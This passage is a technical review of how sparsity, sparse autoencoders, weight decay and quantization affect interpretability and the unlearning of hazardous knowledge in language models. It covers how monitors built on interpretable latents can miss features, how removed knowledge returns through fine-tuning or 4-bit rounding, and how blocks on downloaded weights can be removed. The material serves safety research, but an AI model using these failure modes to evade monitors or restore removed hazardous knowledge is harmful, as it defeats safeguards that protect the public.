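Drori's two models make the fairest comparison, since they share an architecture and training text. The sparse model keeps about 2% of its weights, so out of every million, about 20,000 are non-zero. Of these, 1,900 have a reliable rule and 18,100 don't. In the dense model, all million are non-zero, of which 15,000 have a reliable rule and 985,000 don't. The dense model has more weights that people can describe, but also over 50 times as many that they can't. The number they can't describe matters more to anyone hoping to account for a whole model.

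Most of the rules concern a single token or its immediate neighbours. They describe only when a weight matters, not what it contributes. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model responds to numbers, but its nine incoming weights have different rules, including separate ones for one-, two- and three-digit numbers. The percentages changed by up to 30 points depending on which language model wrote the rules, but the ranking of the four models stayed the same.

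### What experts do

Developers would use expert sparsity even if it didn't help interpretability. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) compares neurons inside experts with those in dense models, using 12 models and 58 concepts from grammar, code, LaTeX (a typesetting language) and ordinary text.

They used a **k-sparse probe**, a simple classifier that can use only k neurons. For the concept "this token is a verb", the method picks the k neurons whose average activity differs most between verbs and other words, then trains the classifier on them. If features overlap, a single neuron also responds to unrelated things, and the classifier needs several neurons to rule out false positives. Good performance at k = 1 therefore suggests that one neuron represents the concept and little else.

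Experts often did nearly as well with one neuron as with many, while dense models did much worse with one. OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion weights per token, did better than a dense 7-billion-weight model from the same family. The effect grew as routing became sparser. Mixtral, which uses a quarter of its experts for each token, did worse than a Qwen3 model that uses about 6%.

Part of the advantage may come from the method. Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on the tokens the router sent to it, then took the best result from any expert in any layer. OLMoE has about a thousand experts, so it had many more chances at a good score than a dense model with a few dozen layers. The router also does some of the classifying. If 95% of the tokens reaching an expert were verbs, a probe that always predicted "verb" would score 0.97 out of 1 on the study's measure, unless the researchers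 rebalanced the sample after routing. These two effects could also explain the difference between Mixtral and Qwen3, because sparser routing means more experts to choose from and more filtering by the router.

Herbst and colleagues then labelled hundreds of experts automatically and found that most had a narrow task, such as closing brackets in LaTeX. They concluded that experts are neither specialists in broad subjects such as biology nor simple detectors of particular tokens. This fits with EMO's standard comparison model, which grouped tokens by features such as prepositions and definite articles. It also helps explain how an expert's neurons can look monosemantic even though Zhou and colleagues found that most of a domain's important neurons are important to other domains too. For example, a neuron that only closes brackets would be monosemantic but important to both mathematics and programming.

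Toy models give a reason to expect less superposition in MoE models. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, trained networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. They compared one dense layer with the same 20 dimensions divided among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The dense layer stored the most features per dimension, and this ratio fell towards one as the number of experts increased. Features stored in different experts don't interfere with each other because they share no dimensions.

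The MoE models' features overlapped less, but the models stored fewer features in total. The dense network also reconstructed its inputs more accurately, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. Chaudhari and colleagues call a model "more monosemantic" if it has less superposition, which is a weaker claim than saying that each neuron represents one concept. Features that don't overlap can still be spread across neurons, as in the 45° rotation.

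*Monet* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) increased the number of experts much further, to 262,144 in each layer. Storing that many separately would take far too much memory, so Monet builds each expert by joining one of 512 first halves to one of 512 second halves. Training adds a load-balancing loss and an **ambiguity loss**, which is one minus the router's highest score for a token. The ambiguity loss is 0.1 for a token with scores of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.5 for a token with scores of 0.5 and 0.5, so lowering it makes each choice more decisive. Both losses can be low at once if different tokens go to different experts, as in the four-subject example.

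The largest Monet model averaged 51.1% on eight benchmarks, compared with 52.0% for a slightly smaller dense model trained on the same amount of text. With five worked examples in the prompt, the scores were 55.0% and 56.7%. This is a modest sacrifice compared with the one weight sparsity requires. The labels for individual experts are plausible but imprecise. One "chemical compounds" expert responds to the letters in SO₂ and CCl₄, but also to "Formula F2" in a sentence about nutrition.

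### Sparse activations inside the model

Activation sparsity can also be built into the model itself. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on short children's stories. Each layer had 8,192 neurons, but only the 8 most active could pass anything on for a given token. They had a language model describe each of 100 neurons from examples, then use the description to guess whether the neuron would be active on new examples. The guesses were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss, 66.7% for a dense model of the same width and 50% for random guessing. For most of the prompts they tested, a circuit of about a dozen neurons could reproduce the model's prediction.

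This design doesn't save compute either. The model has to calculate all 8,192 neurons to find the 8 most active, so it saves only on the second half of the layer's work. If calculating a neuron and passing on its output count as one unit of work each, the sparse layer needs 8,192 + 8 = 8,200 units. The dense layer with the same loss has 1,024 neurons and needs 2,048 units, about a quarter as many. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that MoE designs could supply the extra width with less compute. Unlike Herbst and colleagues, however, they regard the units in ordinary MoE models as still polysemantic.

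They also ran the experiment in the direction developers usually go, distilling one sparse layer into a dense one with 1,024 neurons, an eighth of the width. Each neuron in the small layer then drew most of its activity from about 150 of the original neurons. One of them combined body parts following the word "own", verbs following "they" and expressions of time following "upon". This is close to direct evidence that compression can turn readable neurons into unreadable ones. But the small layer was narrower and also had no limit on active neurons, so the experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed.

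### How a sparsity penalty can hide a feature

Sparse autoencoders apply activation sparsity to an existing model. They are extra networks that someone has to train and run, so they aren't an efficiency measure. But their sparsity penalty has the same form as one that might save compute. Researchers chose it purely for interpretability, so its failures help show how far sparsity can make models easier to interpret.

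The candidate features with which an autoencoder describes a layer's activations x are called latents. Each latent has a direction, and its value f is zero on most inputs. If x̂ is the sum of the directions, weighted by those values, training lowers

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

where no latent can be negative. The first part rewards accurate reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty. Many newer versions instead allow a fixed number of latents to be active, which also rewards an explanation that uses fewer.

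The penalty is a problem when one feature implies another. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) gives the example that India implies Asia. Suppose the layer has perpendicular directions for Asia and India. Out of 100 texts, 60 mention neither, 30 mention Asia but not India, and 10 mention India, which activates both directions. People would like one latent for each feature. The table compares that arrangement with one that has a lower penalty.

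| Texts | Separate features: Asia latent, India latent | Absorbed: Asia latent, India latent |
|---|---|---|
| 60 on neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 30 on Asia but not India | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 10 on India | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Total activity penalised | 50 | 40 |

If the India latent adds both directions at once, the Asia latent can stay inactive on texts about India. The reconstruction is still perfect, and the penalty falls from 50 to 40. This is called **feature absorption**. The India latent now also encodes the Asia feature, so the latent that people would label "Asia" really means "Asia, except India".

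Shi and colleagues extend this argument to partial absorption. If the India latent takes over a share δ of the Asia direction, the penalty is 30 + 10 × (2 − δ). This falls steadily as δ goes from 0 to 1, so training is pushed towards absorption throughout. They caution that this compares one family of solutions and doesn't prove that the best solution overall absorbs. Their version lets the India direction grow longer than the others. If every direction must have length 1, as many autoencoders require, the India latent has to be √2, or about 1.41, to rebuild both features. The penalty is then 44.1, still less than the 50 without absorption.

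Absorption also happens in practice. In a study of Gemma-2-2B that Shi and colleagues review, one latent seemed to detect words beginning with S but did not activate on "short". A latent specific to "short" encoded the first-letter information instead. Across many autoencoders, the average rate of absorption reached about 35%, and it was higher in those with more latents or stronger sparsity. These figures come from a spelling task with hand-chosen thresholds, so they may not apply to other kinds of features.

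A latent that looks reliable but misses some cases is a danger for safety work. Someone who labelled a latent "chemical weapons" after checking its strongest examples might not notice that it never responded to one particular nerve agent. Switching the latent off would leave the model's knowledge of that agent intact, and a monitor based on the latent would not detect the agent.

### How far researchers have fixed absorption

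Several groups have tried to change this incentive. *C²R* (2026) attributes absorption to the usual penalty being computed on one input at a time. Dropping the Asia latent on a single text about India does not increase the loss, and the inconsistency shows up only when that text is compared with others about Asia. The method therefore adds a term for consistency across inputs, and the paper reports much less absorption without worse reconstruction. *Tree SAE* (2026) instead learns a hierarchy of general and specific features. Matryoshka autoencoders train small sets of latents inside larger ones, so that each small set has to reconstruct the input reasonably well on its own. Shi and colleagues object that this builds in a hierarchy from the start and doesn't establish that the model uses the same one.

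Reducing absorption also leaves other errors that the same incentives encourage. *Tree SAE* describes a latent for "red triangle" that replaces separate ones for "red" and "triangle", since one active latent is cheaper than two. Autoencoders with too few latents tend to merge features that often occur together. *HiPACE* (2026) studies a case that is almost the reverse of the India example, though it uses the same word for it. There, a general latent such as "fruit" replaces the separate ones for apple, banana and pear. For an idealised model, *HiPACE* calculates the strength of penalty at which this becomes the cheaper choice:

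λ = α² × k / (k − 1)

Here k is the number of specific features active together, and α measures how distinct they are from their family. With three features and α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375. With α = 1, it is 1.5. Increasing the penalty therefore erases subtle distinctions first, including some that may matter most, such as the difference between a vaccine strain and a dangerous one.

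A more basic doubt is whether autoencoders find a model's real features. Korznikov and colleagues could test this on *Sparse Transformer* because its neurons are known. They created near-ideal conditions by giving an autoencoder the right number of latents and the right number of active ones. Even so, the average match between a real neuron's output and the closest latent was only 0.47, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A **transcoder**, which learns to predict a layer's output from its input, reached 0.71. But transcoders that span several layers can fail in another way. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows in a toy model that they can replace a computation of several steps with a sum of single steps that gives the same answers.

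### Removing knowledge and catching misbehaviour

The readable latents of sparse autoencoders have so far contributed little to monitoring or steering models. Shi and colleagues review a comparison in which classifiers built on these latents did worse, on average, than logistic regression on the same model's activations. That held when data were scarce, unbalanced, mislabelled or different from the training data. The latent-based classifiers did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of simpler classifiers gave no consistent improvement. Another study they cite found that autoencoders were also uncompetitive with simpler methods for steering.

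Good descriptions of an autoencoder's latents are weak evidence that the autoencoder is useful. In one comparison, autoencoders whose directions stayed frozen at random values scored 0.87 on a test of how well descriptions predict a latent's activity, while fully trained ones scored 0.90. Using an autoencoder also harms the model's performance. When Park and colleagues replaced some of Gemma 2 2B's activations with reconstructions, its average benchmark score fell from 57.1% to 47.3% or 33.7%, depending on where in the model they replaced them.

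*Monet* makes the strongest claim about removing knowledge, that a developer can suppress subjects, languages and toxic output by switching off experts without harming general performance. But each expert in Monet is a combination of two halves, and each half also belongs to 511 other experts. The developer can't delete one expert's weights without affecting those others, so switching it off means blocking that combination. This could work well for a model behind a company's own interface, but anyone who downloaded the weights could remove the block.

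The more successful removals, with SGTM, GRAM and REX, didn't depend on interpreting the model's parts. If two deletions lowered a WMDP score equally, interpretable parts might still help a developer see which would do more damage to the model's knowledge of ordinary medicine, but none of these studies tested this.

The best example of readable parts exposing a fault is still the bracket-counting circuit, where the fault was a misplaced bracket in Python. Gao and colleagues hope to train a sparse model alongside a frontier model on a narrow set of examples, such as deception or refusal, which would take less compute than explaining everything the frontier model does. This could catch deception only if the translators between the two models carried over a feature far subtler than whether a quotation mark is single or double.

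## What weight decay does to stored and removed knowledge

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. This could help unlearning, because knowledge that the training text no longer reinforces should fade. But weight decay also affects how features overlap and how readily a model learns from new data, which could make knowledge harder to remove or easier to relearn.

### How fast unused knowledge fades

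The widely used optimiser AdamW applies decay separately from the gradient, an arrangement known as decoupled weight decay. Each step replaces a weight w with

(1 − ηλ)w − ηg

Here g is the gradient after the optimiser has rescaled it, η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and λ is the strength of decay. If a weight gets no gradient, only the first part acts. After t steps, a share (1 − ηλ)ᵗ of the weight is left, which reaches one half when

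t ≈ ln 2 / (ηλ)

With a learning rate of η = 0.0003 and a weight decay coefficient of λ = 0.1, each step removes 0.003% of the weight. The weight halves in about 23,000 steps, and 5% is left after 100,000. Learning rates usually fall during training, so the decay slows in later steps.

The same arithmetic applies to weights that stay in use. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, write a model's final weights as a sum of its starting weights and every update since, each shrunk by the decay that followed it. An update made 23,000 steps ago has shrunk to half its original size. They calculate that by the end of training, the updates from the first 40% of OLMo-7B's run had shrunk to almost nothing. For Llama 3 405B, assuming a weight decay of 0.1, the updates from the first 10% had done so. Early text can still matter indirectly, because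 it influenced all the later updates.

To test whether models forget this way, the researchers trained a model with 124 million weights and mixed benchmark questions into one stretch of the training text, some of them 144 times. Immediately afterwards, the model did much better on those questions than on similar ones it hadn't seen. This advantage disappeared after about 12.5 billion more tokens of new text. The researchers then went back to the point right after the model had seen the questions and continued training with four strengths of weight decay, changing nothing else. Stronger decay made the model forget faster. They tracked the forgetting over 120 steps at the strongest setting, but needed 62,500 steps with weight decay set to 0.1.

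In all four runs, the model forgot faster than the decay formula predicts, so weight decay was not the only cause. New text also seems to overwrite old knowledge. The model forgot even without decay, but forgetting stopped partway when training repeated the same 100 million tokens.

This is of limited help in removing a hazardous subject. Questions spread evenly through training left a stronger trace than those concentrated near the end, and a subject that appears occasionally throughout the training text is spread in much the same way. Bordt and colleagues also measured forgetting by the model's scores and didn't try to recover what it had forgotten.

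Shrinking a weight is also different from erasing what it stores. The half-life formula fits best for an MoE expert that no longer receives tokens and so gets no gradient. If such an expert has two layers of weights with a ReLU between them and no other terms, halving every weight cuts its output to a quarter but leaves the output's direction unchanged. Further training might need to do little more than scale the output back up to recover what the expert stored.

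Fine-tuning is usually too short for decay to matter. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned most of their models at a learning rate of 0.00001, with 64 examples per step and three passes through the data. At that rate and a decay of 0.1, an unused weight would take about 690,000 steps to halve. Fine-tuning on their largest dataset, with 395,000 examples, takes about 18,500 steps, which would shrink the weight by less than 2%. Their smallest dataset takes about 50 steps, which would shrink it by 0.005%. A developer who unlearns a subject and then fine-tunes briefly can't expect decay to remove what remains of it, and the hazardous knowledge left in REX's original experts would probably fade just as little.

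### When decay removed memorised answers

Research on **grokking** gives a clear case of weight decay removing something a network had stored. In grokking, a network memorises its training examples and only much later, often suddenly, starts to get new examples right.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 steps, its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100%.

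The researchers reverse-engineered the network and found that its general method turns each number into an angle. Adding numbers then becomes adding angles, and angles wrap around after a full turn, which gives the modulo. The network had already learned this method before its accuracy on new pairs jumped. The jump came in a later phase, called cleanup, as weight decay removed the memorised answers. Without regularisation, the network never grokked.

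*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) explains why training replaced the memorised answers. Once a network gets every training example right, it can lower its task loss further by making its outputs larger, and so more confident. Weight decay counteracts this by shrinking the weights. Training therefore favours the circuit that produces the largest outputs relative to the size of its weights. Suppose two circuits give identical outputs, but the squares of the weights add up to 100 in one and 25 in the other. Decay pushes training towards the second circuit, because relying on it allows smaller weights without raising the task loss.

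The model could lose its memorised answers here because the general method covered the same pairs. Many hazardous facts have no such substitute. A model can't work out the properties of a particular virus from a general rule as it can work out a sum. If the facts still help to predict the training text, training will keep reinforcing them. Weight decay removes whatever lowers the loss too little for the size of the weights it needs, whether or not it is dangerous.

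Making decay much stronger doesn't make it more selective. In an experiment in *To grok or not to grok* (2023), networks trained with a decay of 20 lost the general solution as well as the memorized examples. Their weights shrank towards zero until they guessed at random on both the training and test examples.

The grokking experiments also ran for far more half-lives. Nanda and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, which gives a half-life of about 690 steps, so the jump at 10,000 steps came after roughly 14 half-lives. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, the same amount of decay would take about 330,000 steps.

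### Whether decay reduces superposition

Decay might also help by reducing superposition, since features that don't overlap should be easier to remove separately. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, tested how decay affects superposition in a toy network trained to compress many features into a few dimensions and then reconstruct them. The features occur independently, some far more often than others. Each has a vector in the compressed space, and the researchers count a feature as represented if its vector is longer than 0.5.

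They varied weight decay from −1 to 1. Negative decay means weight growth, which pushes every arrow towards length 1. With small or negative decay, the network represented nearly all the features, with many overlaps, which they call strong superposition. With large decay, it represented only about as many features as it had dimensions, which they call weak superposition.

A network with weak superposition would be easier to interpret mainly because it leaves out rare features. The task loss can lengthen a rare feature's vector only when that feature occurs, while weight decay shortens it at every training step. With 1,000 features and 100 dimensions, the network would leave out roughly 900 features.

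It would also predict less well. Under strong superposition, each doubling of the toy network's dimensions halved its loss, over a wide range of feature frequencies. Liu and colleagues suggest that encouraging superposition could let small models match larger ones, and they note promising results from methods that keep training stable without decay. If they are right, saving compute would mean more overlap between features, as pessimists about efficiency would predict.

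The decay settings don't transfer to real models. The main experiments use a weight decay of −1 for strong superposition and 0.1 for weak. Language models are also usually trained with 0.1, yet Liu and colleagues found strong superposition in all four families they examined. They suggest the cause may be the different task loss, or that language models have enough dimensions to keep the overlaps small. They looked only at the vectors for individual tokens in the final layer, so the result may not hold for more abstract features.

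In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) studied features that tend to occur together. They took 10,000 common words from Wikipedia text and recorded which of them appeared in each block of 20 lines or paragraphs. A small network then compressed this record and reconstructed it. Overlap can help here because words like "December" and "Christmas" often appear together, so if their arrows overlap, the presence of one strengthens the reconstruction of the other. In 81% of the blocks that contained "Beatles", the network reconstructed the word better than it did when given that word alone.

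Features that share directions also need smaller weights. If each of d features is stored as a vector of length 1, the squared lengths add up to d. If m directions capture all the features' variation, the total can be as low as m. Twelve months arranged in a circle need only two directions, so the total falls from 12 to 2, and weight decay favours the smaller total. With 800 dimensions, related words formed only weak clusters without weight decay, but clear ones with a weight decay of 4.

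The two studies don't really conflict. In both, decay pushes the network to keep its weights small, but the data determine how it does so. The network drops rare features when features are independent, because they have nothing in common to share, but packs related features into shared directions. The studies also measure representation differently. In the months example, each arrow would have a length of √(2/12), or about 0.41, so Liu and colleagues' threshold of 0.5 would count none of the months as represented, although the network could reconstruct them all.

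Features in language are often related, so Prieto and colleagues' result is probably the better guide to language models, though their network is also very simple. It suggests that weight decay could bring a model's representations of hazardous and ordinary biology closer together, making it harder to remove one without damaging the other. Neither study tested this. Weight decay also does not by itself align features with neurons, just as the sum-of-squares penalty does not in the two-neuron example.

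In Prieto and colleagues' results, some words that the network reconstructed poorly still ended up close to related words. When someone inspects a model by looking at which features lie close together, finding a compound's name among other chemical terms therefore doesn't show that the model knows much about the compound.

### Models that adapt more readily

Han and colleagues studied **plasticity**, meaning how well a pretrained model learns a new task in later training. They compared 38 models in five groups, varying only the strength of decay within each group, and fine-tuned most of them on twelve tasks, including mathematics, medical questions and safety. The table shows which of the tested decay values gave the best predictions after pretraining and which gave the best average on six reasoning tasks after fine-tuning.

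| Model | Training tokens per weight | Best decay for prediction | Best decay after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion weights | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1.5 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1.5 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In every group, the weight decay that gave the best results after fine-tuning was above the usual 0.1. With 140 tokens per weight, raising decay from 0.1 to 0.3 slightly increased the pretraining loss, from 2.609 to 2.621, but made the model better after fine-tuning. A developer who chose the setting by pretraining loss alone would miss this improvement. The best value was lower in the longer run, and developers now train many models for longer still, so the advantage of strong decay may shrink further.

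Stronger decay also changed the pretrained models in three ways that might explain the improvement:

- Simple linear classifiers could read the sentiment of film reviews and the topic of news articles more accurately from the models' activations.
- The matrices that determine where attention looks became simpler, with their effective number of dimensions roughly halving at a decay of 1.0.
- The gap between the loss on new text and the loss on training text narrowed, a sign of less overfitting.

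The experiments varied only weight decay, so they show that it caused the better results after fine-tuning. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't show which of these changes was responsible.

Some of these effects could help safety work. If hazardous topics also became easier to read from the activations, a simple classifier could detect them more reliably. Safety training was among the tasks that benefited from stronger decay, so the same plasticity may help developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests.

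Weight decay could also speed up the relearning of removed knowledge, but this is an inference that the experiments don't test. Someone who wants to recover unlearned knowledge fine-tunes the model, and models trained with more weight decay respond better to fine-tuning. Han and colleagues also found that these models sometimes lost more of their earlier abilities during fine-tuning. Unlearning is itself an earlier change to the weights, so later training might undo it more easily too.

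The opposite could also happen, because a model that overfits less may have stored fewer details of its training text, which would leave less to recover. The new tasks in these experiments also differ from relearning, where traces of the old knowledge may help the model learn faster. A fair test would compare each unlearned model with one that had the same weight decay but was never trained on the subject. Otherwise, a model that simply learns everything faster would look as if its unlearning had failed.

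### Knowledge that returns without being taught

In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) made this kind of comparison with image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain from scratch without the forget set. The retrained model shows what complete removal would look like. In the main experiment, they trained a network to sort 50,000 small images into ten classes, then tried to make it forget 500 pictures of aeroplanes. They chose unusual pictures because a network can generally classify a typical aeroplane picture correctly even if it wasn't trained on it.

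Several unlearning methods lowered accuracy on the forgotten images to around 50%, about the same as in the retrained network. The researchers then fine-tuned the unlearned networks on the retained images alone, and accuracy on the forgotten images rose to nearly 100%. The retrained network stayed at about 50%, so the unlearned networks can't have worked out the answers from the retained images and must have kept some trace of the forgotten ones. Recovery was somewhat weaker when the researchers instead used images that the network had never seen.

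Two properties of the weights helped to predict which methods would resist relearning. One was the distance between the original and unlearned networks, which is the square root of the summed squares of all the changes in weights. The methods that failed had barely moved the weights. The other was whether the two networks were linearly connected. To check this, the researchers mixed the weights in varying proportions:

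mixed weights = (1 − a) × original + a × unlearned

If the mixtures stay accurate as a goes from 0 to 1, no barrier separates the two networks, and further training can presumably get back to the original easily. The retrained network had a barrier between it and the original, while networks from the methods that failed often didn't. The distance the weights moved predicted resistance to relearning more reliably than the barrier did. One method created a large barrier without moving the weights far, and it resisted relearning less well than methods that moved them further.

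Weight decay is one way to move the weights. Siddiqui and colleagues tested a method they call catastrophic forgetting, which continues training on the retained images with weight decay switched on. They compared it with weight distortion, which adds random noise to every weight and then trains on the retained images to repair the damage. The table shows percent accuracy for different numbers of passes through the retained images.

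| Method | Passes during unlearning | Forgotten pictures, after unlearning | Forgotten pictures, after relearning | Test images, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decay | 1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.7 |
| Decay | 10 | 94.5 | 99.3 | 93.4 |
| Decay | 50 | 60.0 | 82.2 | 93.1 |
| Decay | 100 | 41.8 | 66.1 | 92.8 |
| Noise | 1 | 43.5 | 61.1 | 90.1 |
| Noise | 100 | 45.8 | 58.6 | 89.6 |

Weight decay eventually made the network forget in a way that partly lasted, while training on the retained images without regularisation did not. But decay took 100 passes, compared with 300 for the original training. The researchers timed unlearning at about 2.5 hours and the original training at about 3, so a developer could have retrained from scratch in only slightly more time. Noise worked in a single pass but lowered the network's accuracy on test images by about 3 points. The methods that resisted relearning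 best generally had the lowest test accuracy.

Decay worked faster here than the half-life formula predicts. At the study's learning rate of 0.00001 and decay of 0.001, AdamW would shrink an unused weight by only about 0.04% in 100 passes. But Siddiqui and colleagues used Adam, an older optimiser that normally adds the decay term to the gradient and then rescales the sum. If a weight's task gradient is tiny, this rescaling can greatly enlarge the decay term, so the choice of optimiser during unlearning affects how much decay can remove.

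A developer also couldn't certify unlearning by distance alone. Image networks like these rescale the output of most layers to a standard size, so doubling every weight in such a layer would move the network a long way without changing its answers or making it forget anything. Distance seems to have worked as a predictor because none of the methods was designed to exploit this. When Siddiqui and colleagues trained explicitly for distance, the method resisted relearning well in the main experiment. It was vulnerable again on a network with nearly twice as many weights, which they attribute to not having adjusted the method's settings.

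*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) combines decay with noise by repeatedly blending a model's weights with freshly randomised ones. If each round cut the original weights' contribution by 10%, about half of it would remain after seven rounds and about 1% after 44. Enough rounds would return the model to roughly its untrained state, so the developer has to balance removing the targeted knowledge against losing the rest of what the model knows.

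## Whether compression undoes unlearning or makes it last

Developers often compress a model after unlearning. Of two common forms of compression, quantization can bring the unlearned knowledge back, while distillation into a new model can make its removal last. Both effects occur because unlearning usually changes the weights very little and leaves most of the knowledge in them. Quantization keeps those weights, apart from rounding, whereas a distilled model that starts from random weights learns only from the unlearned model's outputs.

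### How rounding restores knowledge

In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested models on MUSE, a benchmark for removing copyrighted text. In its book test, a model has to forget the Harry Potter novels but keep what it knows from a fan wiki about them. Verbatim recall is scored from 0 to 100 by how closely the model's continuation of a passage matches the original text.

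They tried gradient ascent and negative preference optimization (NPO), which trains a model to treat the forget text as a rejected answer. They used each method alone and with two ways of protecting other knowledge. One is ordinary training on the retain text. The other, matching, penalises the model for predicting the retain text differently from the original model.

| Model | Verbatim recall, full precision | Verbatim recall, 8 bits | Verbatim recall, 4 bits | Knowledge to keep, full precision | Knowledge to keep, 4 bits |
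|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 | 66.9 | 50.5 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | – | 13.6 | 74.5 | 62.0 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent + retain training | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 | 44.2 | 51.9 |
| Gradient ascent + matching | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 | 33.7 | 51.3 |
| NPO + retain training | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 | 58.6 | 53.2 |
| NPO + matching | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 | 35.1 | 50.4 |

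Zhang and colleagues report that rounding to 4 bits raised the knowledge retained after gradient ascent with matching from 13% to about 89%. The two percentages seem to use different baselines. The unlearned model's score of 13.0 before rounding is 13% of the original model's 99.8, while its score of 75.6 after rounding is 89% of the 85.3 that the original scores at 4 bits. Measured against the unrounded original, the second figure would be 76%. The starting point is also uncertain, because another experiment in the same study gives this method a score of 23.8 before rounding, but the rise is large on any of these figures. Across all the methods that protect other knowledge, the average rose from 21% to 83%.

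The retrained model never saw the novels, and rounding didn't raise its score, so the recovered text must have come from something left in the unlearned weights. The last two columns show that rounding also reversed other effects of unlearning. The four protected models scored from 33.7 to 58.6 on the knowledge they should keep before rounding, and from 50.4 to 53.2 at 4 bits, close to the rounded original's 50.5.

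Suppose, for example, that the weights in a block run from −0.8 to 0.7. At 4 bits, the permitted values in that range are in steps of 0.1. If unlearning changes a weight from 0.32 to 0.33, both values round to 0.3, and the change disappears. At 8 bits, the step is 0.8/128 = 0.00625, so the old weight rounds to 0.31875 and the new one to 0.33125, and the two still differ.

Unlearning makes such small changes because larger ones would damage the rest of the model. MUSE uses a peak learning rate of 0.00001 for unlearning, compared with 0.0003 for the original training of Llama 3 8B. Preserving the model's performance on the retain text also keeps the weights near their old values. Unlearning by gradient ascent alone, which lacks this protection, survived rounding only because the model had lost everything it was supposed to keep.

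Mishra and Mehreen (2026), in *QUAIL*, measured how much unlearning by gradient ascent with retain training changed the weights of a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights. It left 83% of them unchanged. The average change was 0.00003 and the largest was 0.0165, while the gap between adjacent 4-bit values, spaced over the full range of weights, was 0.268. At 4 bits, at least 99.9% of the weights rounded to the same value as in the original model.

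That overlap can't be the whole explanation. At 8 bits, about 99% of the weights also rounded to their old values, yet Zhang and colleagues found that 8-bit models forgot almost as well as unrounded ones. One reason may be that rounding doesn't always erase a small change. A weight that moves from 0.345 to 0.355 crosses the midpoint between 0.3 and 0.4, so at 4 bits it jumps from 0.3 to 0.4. If 1,000 weights each rise by 0.01 from random positions, about 100 will jump by 0.1, so the total rise is about 10 with or without rounding. Rounding therefore concentrates the update in fewer weights and makes it noisier. With Mishra and Mehreen's averages, only about one weight in 9,000 would jump at 4 bits, which may be too few to reproduce the effect of unlearning. The real proportion is probably higher, because quantization software usually gives each block of weights its own rounding step.

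Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, propose a different explanation, that unlearning ends in a narrow valley of the forget loss. If rounding moves the weights by ΔW, the loss becomes approximately

L(W) + g·ΔW + ½ ΔWᵀHΔW

where g is the gradient and H describes how sharply the loss curves. When the curvature is high, even a small movement can undo the forgetting. Wang and colleagues moved an unlearned model's weights in two random directions and found that the forget loss changed much more steeply than the retain loss. Two directions are a tiny sample of the possible ones in a model with 7 billion weights, but the result suggests that the forgetting is fragile even when the disturbance doesn't point back to the original model.

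The two explanations are compatible, but a test could separate them by adding random noise as large as the rounding error without removing the small changes made by unlearning. If the knowledge still came back, fragility would be the better explanation.

### Making unlearning survive rounding

If the changes are too small, one remedy is to make them larger. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate by a factor of 5 to 20 and updated only the modules with the largest gradients on the forget text, a method they call SURE. On the book test, SURE lowered the 4-bit verbatim recall of NPO with retain training from 66.0 to 0.0, but it also lowered the score on knowledge to keep from 53.2 to 43.2. With gradient ascent, SURE left the model almost unable to answer general trivia questions.

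Wang and colleagues instead round some of the weights during unlearning, so training has to find a solution that works with rounded values. They round the rows that matter most to the forget text relative to the retain text, and update only the layers with the strongest forget gradients relative to their retain gradients. The table gives 4-bit results on MUSE's news test, in which the model should forget some BBC articles and remember others.

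| Model at 4 bits | Verbatim recall | Knowledge to forget | Knowledge to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the articles | 18.5 | 36.0 | 46.5 |
| Gradient ascent + matching | 33.8 | 50.9 | 45.8 |
| The same with SURE | 19.3 | 34.6 | 32.5 |
| The same with Wang and colleagues' method | 22.2 | 33.0 | 38.9 |

A model that never saw the articles scores 36.0 on the knowledge to forget, so a score of 33.0 is not a sign of poor unlearning. Both repairs remove about as much of this knowledge as they should. But they also lose some of the knowledge that retraining would keep, although Wang and colleagues' method loses less than SURE.

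QUAIL takes an indirect approach, changing the model's outputs in the hope that the weights will follow. Before a model picks a token, it gives every possible token a raw score, or logit. QUAIL adds a loss that, for each token, is

max(0, 0.5 − |new logit − old logit|)

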